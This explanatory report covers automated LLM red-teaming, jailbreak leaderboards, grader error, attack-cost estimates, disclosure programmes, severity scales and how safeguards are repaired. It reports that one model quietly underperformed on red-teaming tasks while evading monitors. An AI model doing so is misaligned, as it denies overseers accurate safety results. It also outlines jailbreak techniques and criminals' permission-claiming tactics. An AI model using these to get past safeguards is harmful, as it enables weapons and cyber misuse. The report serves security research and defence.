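Expert red-teaming is expensive, and its results are hard to compare across models because no two teams attack in quite the same way. A program can send identical attacks to dozens of models for little more than the cost of computing. Automated methods that can read a model's internal numbers also discover unnatural-looking prompts that human testers often miss, according to *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025).

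### The attack loop

An automated red-teamer repeats five steps:

1. A program proposes an attack. The program may be a language model that writes prompts or a simple script that recombines known techniques.
2. It sends the attack to the target.
3. A judge model grades the answer.
4. The program keeps the attacks that worked, or came close, as material for the next round.
5. It compares new attacks with the ones it has kept and favours those that are different.

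Without the last step, the program tends to find one weakness and keep rewording the same attack. Five hundred successful attacks might then exploit a single flaw, while other flaws go unnoticed.

The loop also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly counts some answers as successes, the program builds new attacks from the prompts that produced them and drifts towards prompts that fool the judge instead of the target. People therefore have to check a sample of the successes.

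A test that finds no successful attacks can also mislead if the attacking model performed below its ability. In *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, Kovacs (2026) reports that Astra quietly underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. Running the same attacker against a deliberately weakened target would help show whether the attacker was holding back.

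### Static and adaptive tests

A static test uses a fixed list of attacks, while in an adaptive test the attacker learns from each result. An automated attack loop can produce either kind. If a program develops 100 jailbreaks against one model and a tester then runs them unchanged on another, the test of the second model is static.

Static tests are easy to run and repeat, but they make a defence look stronger than it is. A near miss counts as a failed attack, though an adaptive attacker would build on it. Developers can also block the exact wording of published jailbreaks without fixing the underlying weakness. On Qwen, Bayoumi and colleagues' layered defence failed more than four times as often against an adaptive attacker as against fixed prompts. McKenzie and colleagues' method, which defeats a system's layers one at a time, succeeded 71% of the time where conventional attacks had never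 succeeded.

The choice of test can also change which model looks safest. Cisco, a networking and security company, attacked 15 closed models with single prompts and with longer conversations. According to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026), success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single prompts and from 7.9% to 88.3% for conversations, and the models ranked differently in the two tests. A conversation gives an attacker the chance to adapt, though a tester can also write every message in advance. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) adds that overall averages hide large differences, because a single attack strategy could work 80 to 89 percentage points more often on one model than on another.

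### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The most detailed public comparison of models on dangerous requests is a static test that the research organisation FAR.AI ran in June and July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques from papers, code repositories and online forums, plus a few of their own. They adapted the techniques instead of copying them, because developers tend to patch widely shared prompts.

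Twenty-three of the techniques carry the harmful request, 21 support it (by claiming authority, for example), 17 change its form, and 6 are follow-up messages. They can be combined in more than 100 million ways. FAR.AI drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

The 360 harmful requests cover five domains, with 72 in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical questions with little or no legitimate use, which outside experts reviewed, and half state a harmful purpose openly. To avoid running every combination on every request, FAR.AI used three stages:

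1. It tried each combination on 8 requests per domain and kept those that worked on at least half.
2. It tried the survivors on 24 new requests, again keeping those that worked on at least half.
3. It ran the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the domain. Those that worked on at least 75% counted as universal jailbreaks.

An attack with a true success rate of 75% has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage, so the shortcut discards few effective attacks.

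| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | 0 | 0 | 18 | 63 |
| Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | 0 | 0 | 231 | 385 |
| Average cost of finding one at random | over $14,000 | over $14,000 | $278 | $58 |
| Plain biology requests blocked before the model answered | 100% | 90% | 99% | 82% |
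| Plain explosives requests blocked before the model answered | 100% | 8% | 0% | 0% |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The expert hadn't tuned their combinations to any particular model.

The last two rows of the table show a separate check in which FAR.AI sent the requests without a jailbreak. All four services blocked most biology requests before the model could answer, and biology was the only domain in which random search found no universal jailbreak on any model. Gemini and Grok blocked no explosives requests this way, and both had universal jailbreaks in that domain. This fits the case for separate filters, but filters can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.6 Sol also blocked few explosives requests at that stage and still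 resisted the attacks, presumably through its refusal training or a later layer.

FAR.AI also proposes a pass mark, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily found version of these jailbreaks can reliably make the model give practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. To meet the standard, FAR.AI recommends independent input and output filters, activation probes, monitoring of the model's reasoning, and tests that combine techniques. It argues that developers have no good excuse for failing, because other developers already use publicly described defences against every weakness FAR.AI found. A model that passes may still be vulnerable to adaptive attacks, which the standard doesn't cover.

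The test also leaves out harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would pass. In July 2026, Fable 5 came fairly close to refusing everything in biology, because its launch filter still blocked nearly the whole subject. Its clean result in biology shows that the filter was hard to get past, but not that it could distinguish dangerous requests from homework questions.

### What the graders missed

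Three automated graders checked whether each answer complied with the request, how relevant it was, and what share of the expected harmful details it contained. An attack counted as successful only if all three scores were high enough. FAR.AI's red-teamers then labelled 600 answers by hand and rechecked every disagreement. The graders had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the unsuccessful attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

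These missed successes make the 75% cut-off stricter than it looks. If the graders miss successes at the same rate for every attack, an attack has to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology they missed a third of successes, so even an attack that always worked would score only about 67% on average and wouldn't count as universal. The miss rate must vary between attacks, because the expert's combinations included ten universal biological jailbreaks against the older Grok 4.3. Still, the lack of such jailbreaks on the newer models is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

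The graders also didn't check whether the answers were correct. Some jailbreaks make a model less capable, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4, so some of FAR.AI's successful attacks may have produced poor instructions. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss of capability disappears as models improve, and they doubt it could explain such a large gap between models.

### How the cost of a jailbreak is calculated

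FAR.AI's headline cost is a simple average:

cost = money spent on attempts / universal jailbreaks found

Random search found 63 jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 at $58 each, which implies a total cost of about $3,650. It found 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro at $278 each, which implies a total of about $5,000.

A real attacker needs only one jailbreak and would stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore make a second estimate for an attacker who tries each combination on 8 requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and otherwise tests it on 103 requests in total. About that many are needed to distinguish an 85% success rate from a 75% one.

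Suppose each attempt costs 2 cents, one combination in ten survives the first check, and one in 50 turns out to be universal:

average attempts per combination = 8 + 10% × (103 − 8) = 17.5

cost = 17.5 × 50 × $0.02 = $17.50

Without the quick first check, the attacker would run all 103 requests on every combination and pay 103 × 50 × $0.02 = $103.

FAR.AI then raises the estimate if the successful attacks are similar, because it counts ten versions of one idea as a single weakness. This is questionable as a measure of cost, because someone who draws combinations at random is just as likely to hit one of ten near-copies as one of ten unrelated attacks. The adjustment is more useful as a sign of how many separate repairs the developer has to make.

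The second method puts the cost of a universal jailbreak at $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, across domains other than biology. Grok is the weaker model by both methods, but its weakest domain differs between them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives Grok's lowest simple average as $24, for cyber. In the second estimate, cyber is the most expensive of Grok's four vulnerable domains to jailbreak, perhaps because many of its cyber jailbreaks were similar or only just reached the cut-off.

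The announcement also says $58 was enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested". The technical report doesn't support this, because a jailbreak had to work in only one domain to count, and none was universal in biology.

FAR.AI found no jailbreak for the two strongest models, so their figure of about $14,000 comes from the same reasoning as the 3/*n* limit. If none of 1,000 random combinations is universal, the true share is probably below 3 in 1,000, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average. FAR.AI reports the same $14,200 for every pairing of model and domain in which it found nothing, including biology on Grok. The number therefore reflects how much FAR.AI searched and can't show whether Claude or GPT is stronger. A lucky attacker might spend much less, and the estimate doesn't apply to one who adapts.

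None of these costs includes the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit or replacing banned accounts. The order of the models is more trustworthy than the dollar amounts, because when FAR.AI changed its assumptions, the estimates moved considerably but Grok was always the cheapest to break and Gemini the next cheapest.

### Why experts broke a model that passed

GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,500 combinations, but the UK AI Security Institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing. The results are compatible because the attackers differed. FAR.AI's attacker uses known techniques and does not adapt after a refusal. The institute's experts could invent new techniques, see which classifier had stopped them and try again. They also attacked long tasks that the model carried out with tools, whereas FAR.AI sent only chat messages. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks that the institute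 reported before launch, so FAR.AI also tested a somewhat stronger system.

FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, acknowledged in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. Passing it means that an amateur with a collection of public jailbreaks will probably fail, but it is poor evidence that a skilled team with a few weeks would fail too.

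Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports a similar outcome from covert tests by another government body, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. In spring 2026 its testers got a feasible attack plan from each of the four services in under 12 hours. Two of the plans were for bombs and two were for attacks on the electrical grid, one with a drone and one with firearms. The services may have been running older models than the ones FAR.AI tested, and a filter for chemical or cyber requests might not detect a plan to shoot at electrical equipment. But the tests do show that a patient person could get a feasible attack plan from Claude or ChatGPT.

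### Different definitions of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's definition of a universal jailbreak requires success on 75% of a domain's requests, while Anthropic's bounty programme requires passing answers to all eight of its target questions. Six of eight is 75%, so FAR.AI's universal jailbreaks are closer to what Anthropic calls high-risk vulnerabilities. Davies defines a universal jailbreak as one that lets someone carry out a harmful process that takes many exchanges with the model, consistently and with accurate information.

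The cut-off can reverse a ranking. If one attack works on 80% of requests to model A and no others work, while 40 attacks each work on 70% of requests to model B, then a cut-off of 75% gives A one universal jailbreak and B none. Lowering the cut-off to 65% gives B 40, while A still has one. On FAR.AI's leaderboard, the order stayed the same for every cut-off from 60% to 90% because the gap between the models was so wide, but models with closer results could easily change places.

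No cut-off for how widely a jailbreak must work corresponds exactly to danger. If a project needs ten answers, and a jailbreak has an independent 75% chance of getting each one, it gets all ten only about 6% of the time. But the attacker could fill the gaps with a second jailbreak or a textbook, unless the missing answers are the ones that matter most. Someone who needs a single fact doesn't need a universal jailbreak. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum has proposed grading how widely a jailbreak works instead of setting one cut-off.

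### Other scoreboards and newer models

FAR.AI promised to add new models as they came out, but in November 2026 its announcement still gave results for only the four July models. Other organisations have tested newer models using different measures.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes tests of chemical and biological safeguards on 54 models. The tests estimate the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets harmful help. For chemical weapons, the figures are 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026. For biological weapons, they are 2.9% and 6.2%. If attempts were independent, an attacker making 50 attempts on chemical weapons would succeed at least once about half the time on Astra and 95% of the time on Neon. The tests measure single harmful answers, not universal jailbreaks, so these results don't contradict a clean result on a test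 like FAR.AI's.

Gray Swan also runs public contests, which let people adapt their attacks. In its late November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which about 2.8% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. About a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once.

MLCommons, an industry group that writes benchmarks, measures how much a model's safety falls under attack. It grades each model on ordinary harmful prompts, repeats the test with publicly known jailbreaks, and calls the difference the resilience gap. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports an average fall of 19.81 percentage points across 39 text models in version 0.5 of the benchmark. Readers need the starting score as well as the gap, because a model that falls from 60% safe to 55% is much less safe than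 one that falls from 98% to 88%, even though its gap is smaller.

The security company F5 scores models out of 100 each month. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 98.01, and Grok 4.5 lowest, at 45.20, well below Grok 4.3's 70.28 (F5 Labs, 2026). FAR.AI's results agree about both ends of the ranking, which makes those placings more credible because the two organisations built their tests separately. Three Anthropic models were within 0.61 points of one another, too close for their order to mean much.

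Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduces an index that, unlike these measures, accounts for needless refusals. It combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of similar harmless ones that it answers, and gives the refusals more weight. Closed models are tested through their developers' own services, but downloadable ones are run without any added classifiers, as an attacker would run them. A downloadable model's low score therefore fairly reflects what an attacker can get from it, but not the safety of a well-protected service built on it.

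### Whether real attackers work this way

Direct evidence of what attackers type into AI tools is rare. In August 2026, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, published an analysis of hackers' prompt logs from coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes users who usually got the model to comply simply by claiming permission, for instance by saying that they owned the equipment or were taking part in a security competition. Some split the work across sessions and files, described it in neutral words, or left standing approval in files that the model would read later. The paper describes no elaborate jailbreaks or encoded requests. One model began to object to a man's tool for flooding websites with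 traffic, but only after writing most of it.

FAR.AI's test includes false claims of authority, but attaches them to requests that have almost no innocent explanation. The hackers mostly asked for things that a security professional might also want, so a claim of permission was believable. They also worked with coding agents over many sessions, which FAR.AI didn't test. A model can therefore do very well on the leaderboard and still help a criminal who asks for ordinary-looking code. To be more realistic in this respect, the test would need dual-use requests whose purpose is visible only across a whole project, rather than more difficult jailbreaks.

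The logs are also biased, because Talos could study only hackers careless enough to leave their logs exposed. A disciplined group may use better jailbreaks and leave no logs behind. The logs don't show how many other people gave up after a refusal. They also concern cybercrime, so they are weak evidence of how someone would seek help with a biological weapon, where a claim of permission is less plausible and the filters are stricter.

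### The argument about the weakest model

An attacker refused by one model can try another. FAR.AI concludes that security across the industry depends on the weakest capable model that attackers can reach, so Anthropic's filters do little good if Grok will answer the same question. For example, in FAR.AI's own work, Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, to write many of their harmful requests and the answers behind their grading rubrics. *Security Stress Test* (2026), an earlier FAR.AI study, found that low-skill attackers got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time. A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked on it unchanged.

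Someone who switches models sometimes loses only a little capability. On F5 Labs' measure of capability, Grok 4.5 scored 53.8% and Fable 5 scored 59.9%. The downloadable GLM-5.2 scored 51.1%, which ranked fourth among 31 model lines, but it ranked 24th for security. F5 cites an estimate that downloadable models were about four months behind the best closed ones.

But the argument is weakest for abilities that only one or two models have. If only the newest model can find a particular kind of security flaw, its safeguards can give everyone else a few months to prepare before a less guarded model catches up. The argument is strongest for knowledge that many models share, because guarding the newest model achieves little if an older one already knows enough to help with an attack.

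Real attackers also don't seem to search very systematically for the weakest model. Cisco Talos saw one person abandon a model that refused and finish the job on an uncensored one, but Axios reports that the hackers mostly used closed models. They may have preferred those models for their convenience and quality, or the safeguards may have given them too little trouble to make them switch. In the second case, better safeguards would push more of them to other models. Even then, each model they try before finding one that works gives another developer a chance to notice them, and the less determined may stop looking.

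## Reporting jailbreaks and grading their severity

Developers arrange most of the tests described so far, but people also find jailbreaks independently. A developer can fix these only after hearing about them, so finders need somewhere to report them and a reason to do so. The developer then has to decide how urgent each report is. Companies have not yet agreed on a scale for this, though Anthropic has drafted one for cyber jailbreaks.

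### How a report reaches the developer

The most formal way to report a jailbreak is through a bounty programme, in which the developer chooses among applicants, has them sign a confidentiality agreement and pays for jailbreaks that meet its criteria. Anyone can report a jailbreak through an open channel. In summer 2026 Anthropic opened one for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 on HackerOne, a site many companies use to receive security reports.

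Any user can also press a feedback button, but developers learn little that way. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026), Rich Barton-Cooper of MATS, an AI safety non-profit, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI describe trying Google's button. They marked an answer as unsafe and got no acknowledgement. On a separate form for unlawful content, Google warns that it may take no action. Neither the button nor the form has a place to describe the method that produced the answer, which a developer would need to fix the flaw.

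Some people post their jailbreaks on social media. The developer hears about these quickly, but so do attackers.

Reports can also pass through a government. The UK AI Security Institute sent OpenAI the jailbreaks it found in GPT-5.6 Sol before launch. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Amazon researchers reportedly got past Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and their report reached the US government, whose response led Anthropic to suspend the model in June 2026.

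Developers also tell each other about some jailbreaks. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have signed an agreement to share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks. But the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear exactly how members use the agreement, so somebody who reports a jailbreak to one member can't tell whether the others will hear of it.

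### What the developers' terms allow

These were the main terms in August 2026, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe them:

| Developer and type of harm | Who can report | Pay | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Accepted applicants | Bounty | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic: cyber, Fable 5 only | Anyone | None | No agreement to sign; the finder can publish after coordinating the timing and can tell other developers |
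| OpenAI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Accepted applicants | Bounty | Covers prompts, answers, findings and messages |
| Google DeepMind | Users, through product feedback | None | No jailbreak programme |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Anyone, by email | None | Jailbreaks excluded from the bounty |
| Meta | No specific route | None | Jailbreaks excluded from the bounty |

An email address for reporting jailbreaks is useful only if somebody answers the reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI's safety address, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

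Anthropic's two channels differ sharply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this to outside pressure, since the open cyber channel appeared after the government's intervention over Fable 5. The subject may also matter, because publishing a working jailbreak for biological weapons could do more lasting damage than publishing one for a patchable software flaw. That is a much stronger reason to restrict what finders publish than to restrict who can send a report.

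### The dispute over confidentiality

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object most strongly to AI bounty agreements that never expire. In ordinary software security, someone who found a flaw traditionally kept quiet for a few months while the company fixed it, then published. Under the AI agreements, they may never be able to tell a government or the public what happened. It is also unclear whether someone who signs with one company can warn another whose model has the same weakness. This matters most for jailbreaks that work on many models.

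People who refuse to sign have few safe alternatives. Testing a model for harmful answers can break the developer's usage rules, and the legal protection that companies promise security researchers may not clearly cover jailbreaks. Some potential testers seem to be staying away. When OpenAI advertised a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, users of the forum Hacker News complained that the agreement would silence them and that they'd have no recourse if OpenAI rejected a submission.

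Their other main complaint is that the companies grade the reports themselves, often against rubrics the finder can't see. A developer that advertises how well its models resist attack has a reason to give a successful attack a low grade. Gleave says that companies dispute severity and set their own timetables for repairs even with FAR.AI, which has contacts at many of them. In some campaigns, Anthropic has at least shown testers sample rubrics.

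Both men look for jailbreaks, and FAR.AI tests models for developers and governments, so they would benefit from better terms, but anyone can check the terms they quote. Their suggestion that companies ignore reports for fear of creating evidence for a lawsuit is more speculative. Legal scholars have warned of that incentive since 2024, but an understaffed safety team could also leave an email unanswered.

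Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because fixing such flaws "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". This is partly right, since a software company can often fix a reported bug by changing a few lines of code, while blocking one wording of a jailbreak may leave the underlying weakness in place. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Even if repairs take as long as Google says, it would still be better off learning of the flaw early, and it could restrict the account or widen a filter in the meantime.

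There is a strong case for keeping a jailbreak secret until the flaw is fixed, since novices can copy a published one. Some reason for secrecy remains after one company's fix, because the same technique may work on a competitor's model or on a downloaded one that nobody can update. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would therefore keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential. They want finders to be free to notify governments and other affected developers before there is a fix, and to describe their work publicly in general terms once there is one or a set period has passed. This would preserve most of the protection that secrecy gives the public, while companies would mainly lose control over news of their failures.

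### A clearinghouse for reports

They also ask developers to publish their grading rubrics, accept reports all year and share more data with each other. In the medium term, they want an independent clearinghouse to handle reports for the whole industry:

1. A finder whose identity the clearinghouse has checked submits the jailbreak once.
2. The clearinghouse grades it against a common rubric, with help from outside specialists.
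3. It notifies every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and sets a limited period of secrecy for repairs.
4. When that period ends, it helps the finder publish with credit, pays a bounty from a fund that the developers provide, and releases statistics on how often jailbreaks occur and how long repairs take.

The reporting of AI flaws is modelled on the work of the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated repairs of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and three other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the centre's existing process. People who find a flaw don't have to work out whom to contact at each company, but the tool can't make a company respond.

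A clearinghouse would be a target for theft because it would hold working jailbreaks for many models. A fixed deadline would also favor developers who can retrain a filter in days over those who can't. But a clearinghouse could tell governments that a developer had ignored a report, which a researcher bound by a confidentiality agreement may be unable to do.

In August 2026, the Linux Foundation announced plans for SAFE, a neutral exchange whose members would report AI security incidents confidentially so that others could learn from them, according to Cybersecurity Dive. SAFE would cover failures that occur in use, so it would complement a clearinghouse for jailbreaks that researchers find before anyone is hurt.

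### How the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale works

A clearinghouse needs a common way to grade what it receives. Software security has the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a counterpart for jailbreaks, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS), which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The grader scores a jailbreak on four axes:

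| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools do the same | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack it works for | A single vulnerability | Many targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, on the first or second try |
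| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public, or almost as easy to find |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills. A jailbreak would score high for capability gain and low for ease if its output impressed a professional hacker but an expert in language models needed all day to operate it. Unreliable output lowers the capability score, because an attacker who has to pick the one good answer out of ten still needs the expertise the model was supposed to replace.

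The grader adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the grader stops and assigns CJS-0, however easy or well known the technique is.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's example ratings. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a common way of attacking databases, is CJS-0 if it follows ordinary tutorials.

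The grader can raise the calculated level but not lower it. The grader might raise it because the model found a serious, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak was narrow or unreliable. The grader might also raise it because the developer has no quick way to block the technique, or because the technique becomes more dangerous when combined with another unfixed jailbreak.

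### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the capability axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it at that time, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored high for capability gain because the attacker would have gained a great deal. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the score is zero because every security scanner already detects it, and the level drops to CJS-0.

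The rule against lowering a score applies to the grader's judgement within one assessment, so it doesn't conflict with this example, which compares assessments made years apart. A CJS level therefore needs a date, and a developer with a backlog of unfixed jailbreaks would have to regrade them as other tools improve.

The example also shows how a grader could underestimate a jailbreak. Researchers often demonstrate a technique on a known flaw, because they can check the answer and nobody gets hurt. A grader who looks only at that demonstration will score the capability gain as zero and stop before considering breadth. But the same technique might get the model to find flaws that nobody knows about. To avoid this, the grader has to find out what else the jailbreak unlocks, which takes more testing than a typical report contains.

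### Who decides what other tools can do

The reported jailbreak of Fable 5 shows how much a severity grade depends on the baseline. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the demonstrations in the report, so by that comparison the jailbreak added almost no capability. Willison quotes Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed the report at Anthropic's request, as saying the prompts were simply defensive requests. The US government evidently considered the same behaviour dangerous.

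A shared scale would have narrowed that argument to which other models could do the same work and how reliably, which an independent laboratory could test. That is probably the scale's greatest practical value. It wouldn't have settled the argument by itself, because the company whose model was under suspicion also ran the comparison.

A jailbreak's grade also depends on whether the grader compares the model with competitors whose safeguards are working or with jailbroken competitors. Grok 4.5, for example, is easy to jailbreak. If everything a jailbroken Grok can do counts as widely available, then a jailbreak of Claude that unlocks the same abilities gets a low grade because it gives an attacker almost nothing new. That grade may describe the extra risk correctly, but it means that one company's weak safeguards lower the grades of everyone else's failures and reduce the pressure to fix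 them.

### Whether the scores should be added

Adding scores can suit a scale whose levels multiply. If each axis measures the logarithm of some factor, the sum of the scores is the logarithm of the factors multiplied together:

log(*a* × *b* × *c* × *d*) = log *a* + log *b* + log *c* + log *d*

Suppose each point on any axis doubles the danger. In a hypothetical example, a secret jailbreak that produces expert-level work scores 4 for capability gain, 1 for breadth, 1 for ease and 0 for discoverability. A better-known one that mostly helps beginners scores 1, 2, 2 and 1. Both total 6, so both count as 2⁶, or 64, times as dangerous as a jailbreak that scores 0 on every axis, and they get the same severity level.

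Adding the scores makes sense only if a point means the same on each axis, which seems unlikely. Going from help for beginners to help for experts could make an attack many times worse, while going from five tries to one saves an attacker a few minutes. The two jailbreaks in the example also call for different responses. A developer should block the better-known one at once, because beginners may already be using it. There is more time to repair the secret one thoroughly, but it could do far more harm if a skilled team found it. Developers can learn more from the four separate scores than from their total, so it would make sense to publish all four.

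CVSS has a similar weakness. Resilient Cyber cites research in which fixing software flaws in order of CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing them at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and adopted a method that uses more information about each case. For jailbreaks, that information would include what the model has access to, because a jailbroken agent that controls a company's servers can do more harm than a customer-service chatbot that can only give bad answers.

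### The developer's interest in a low grade

The rule against lowering a score prevents a company from calculating CJS-3 and announcing CJS-2. But the company still makes the judgements that go into the calculation, so it can get a lower total by scoring capability gain low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting finders appeal to an independent expert. If a company overruled the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision, which would also appear in published statistics.

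Scoring discoverability gives finders an incentive to publish jailbreaks. A jailbreak that a trusted finder keeps confidential scores zero on that axis, while one posted online gets the full score. This accurately reflects the immediate danger, but it gives a responsible finder a lower grade than an irresponsible one for the same work. Anthropic's cyber channel pays nothing, so the grade doesn't affect finders' earnings there yet. If developers start paying by CJS level, they should exclude discoverability when calculating payments.

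Other graders use different criteria. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes how a bounty programme for AI flaws rates techniques from 0 to 10, based on how many models and companies they affect, how many subjects they work for and how dangerous the answers are. Finders can test their answers against the pass mark before submitting them. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, is developing a broader scale called AIVSS that also covers problems such as poisoned training data. Resilient Cyber's author, a founding member of AIVSS, would prefer the jailbreak scale to move to a body like OWASP, because companies that grade their own products will struggle to convince anyone else.

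The Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating in November 2026 that also borrows from CVSS. Ferreira lists its criteria as capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. This suggests that the large developers are converging on similar criteria, though the Forum's members are again the companies that would receive the grades.

### What laws and public commitments require

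A high severity grade doesn't by itself require a developer to tell anyone. The Forum's issue brief distinguishes voluntary information sharing, which companies can do informally and on terms they agree on, from incident reporting, which is a formal notification. Legal duties mostly concern incident reporting.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Under a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply, a company must send its first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or within ten days of learning that it was involved in a death. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the code's safety chapter into a template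 for developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger. When a user misuses a model, both the European and Californian reporting duties generally apply only if harm actually occurs. Reporting a universal jailbreak that nobody has yet used doesn't trigger either deadline, so the public may never hear about it if the researcher who found it has signed a confidentiality agreement.

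An older set of voluntary commitments, which seven companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI made to the White House in July 2023, comes closer to covering such reports. The companies agreed to have insiders and outsiders red-team their models, and either to reward people who disclose weaknesses such as unsafe behaviour or to include AI systems in their existing bounty programmes. Google and Meta can argue that a bounty for conventional security flaws in their AI products satisfies the second option, even though it excludes jailbreaks.

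## Updating safeguards when a new kind of jailbreak appears

When a developer learns of a working jailbreak, millions of people may be using the model, and some may already know about it. The developer can block the exact prompt reported within minutes, but an attacker can get around the block by rewording it. A lasting fix has to stop the whole family of related jailbreaks without letting old attacks work again or refusing many more ordinary requests.

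### The repair cycle

Engineers first reproduce the attack. They run the reported prompts many times, because a model's answers vary, and check whether the answers would help somebody do harm. If the company stores conversations, engineers can also look for other people who have used the method. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) cites jailbreak research as a reason for keeping customers' Fable data for 30 days.

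The engineers then rerun the attack and record each layer's score to find out which layer failed. If the first stage of a cascade scored the attack as harmless, for example, retraining the second stage would not stop it. If every layer applied its rules correctly and the rules allowed the request, the developer has to rewrite the policy or accept the result.

A full repair takes time. In the meantime, the developer may ban the accounts involved, lower the threshold at which a filter blocks a request, or send all requests on a subject to a weaker model. These measures are crude because they also affect harmless requests.

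A language model writes variants of the attack, using the same trick for other harmful requests and varying the wording and language. The training set also needs harmless requests in the same disguise. Without them, a filter retrained to catch attacks hidden in fiction might start blocking novelists' harmless requests. The developer then retrains the layer that missed the attack on the old and new examples together.

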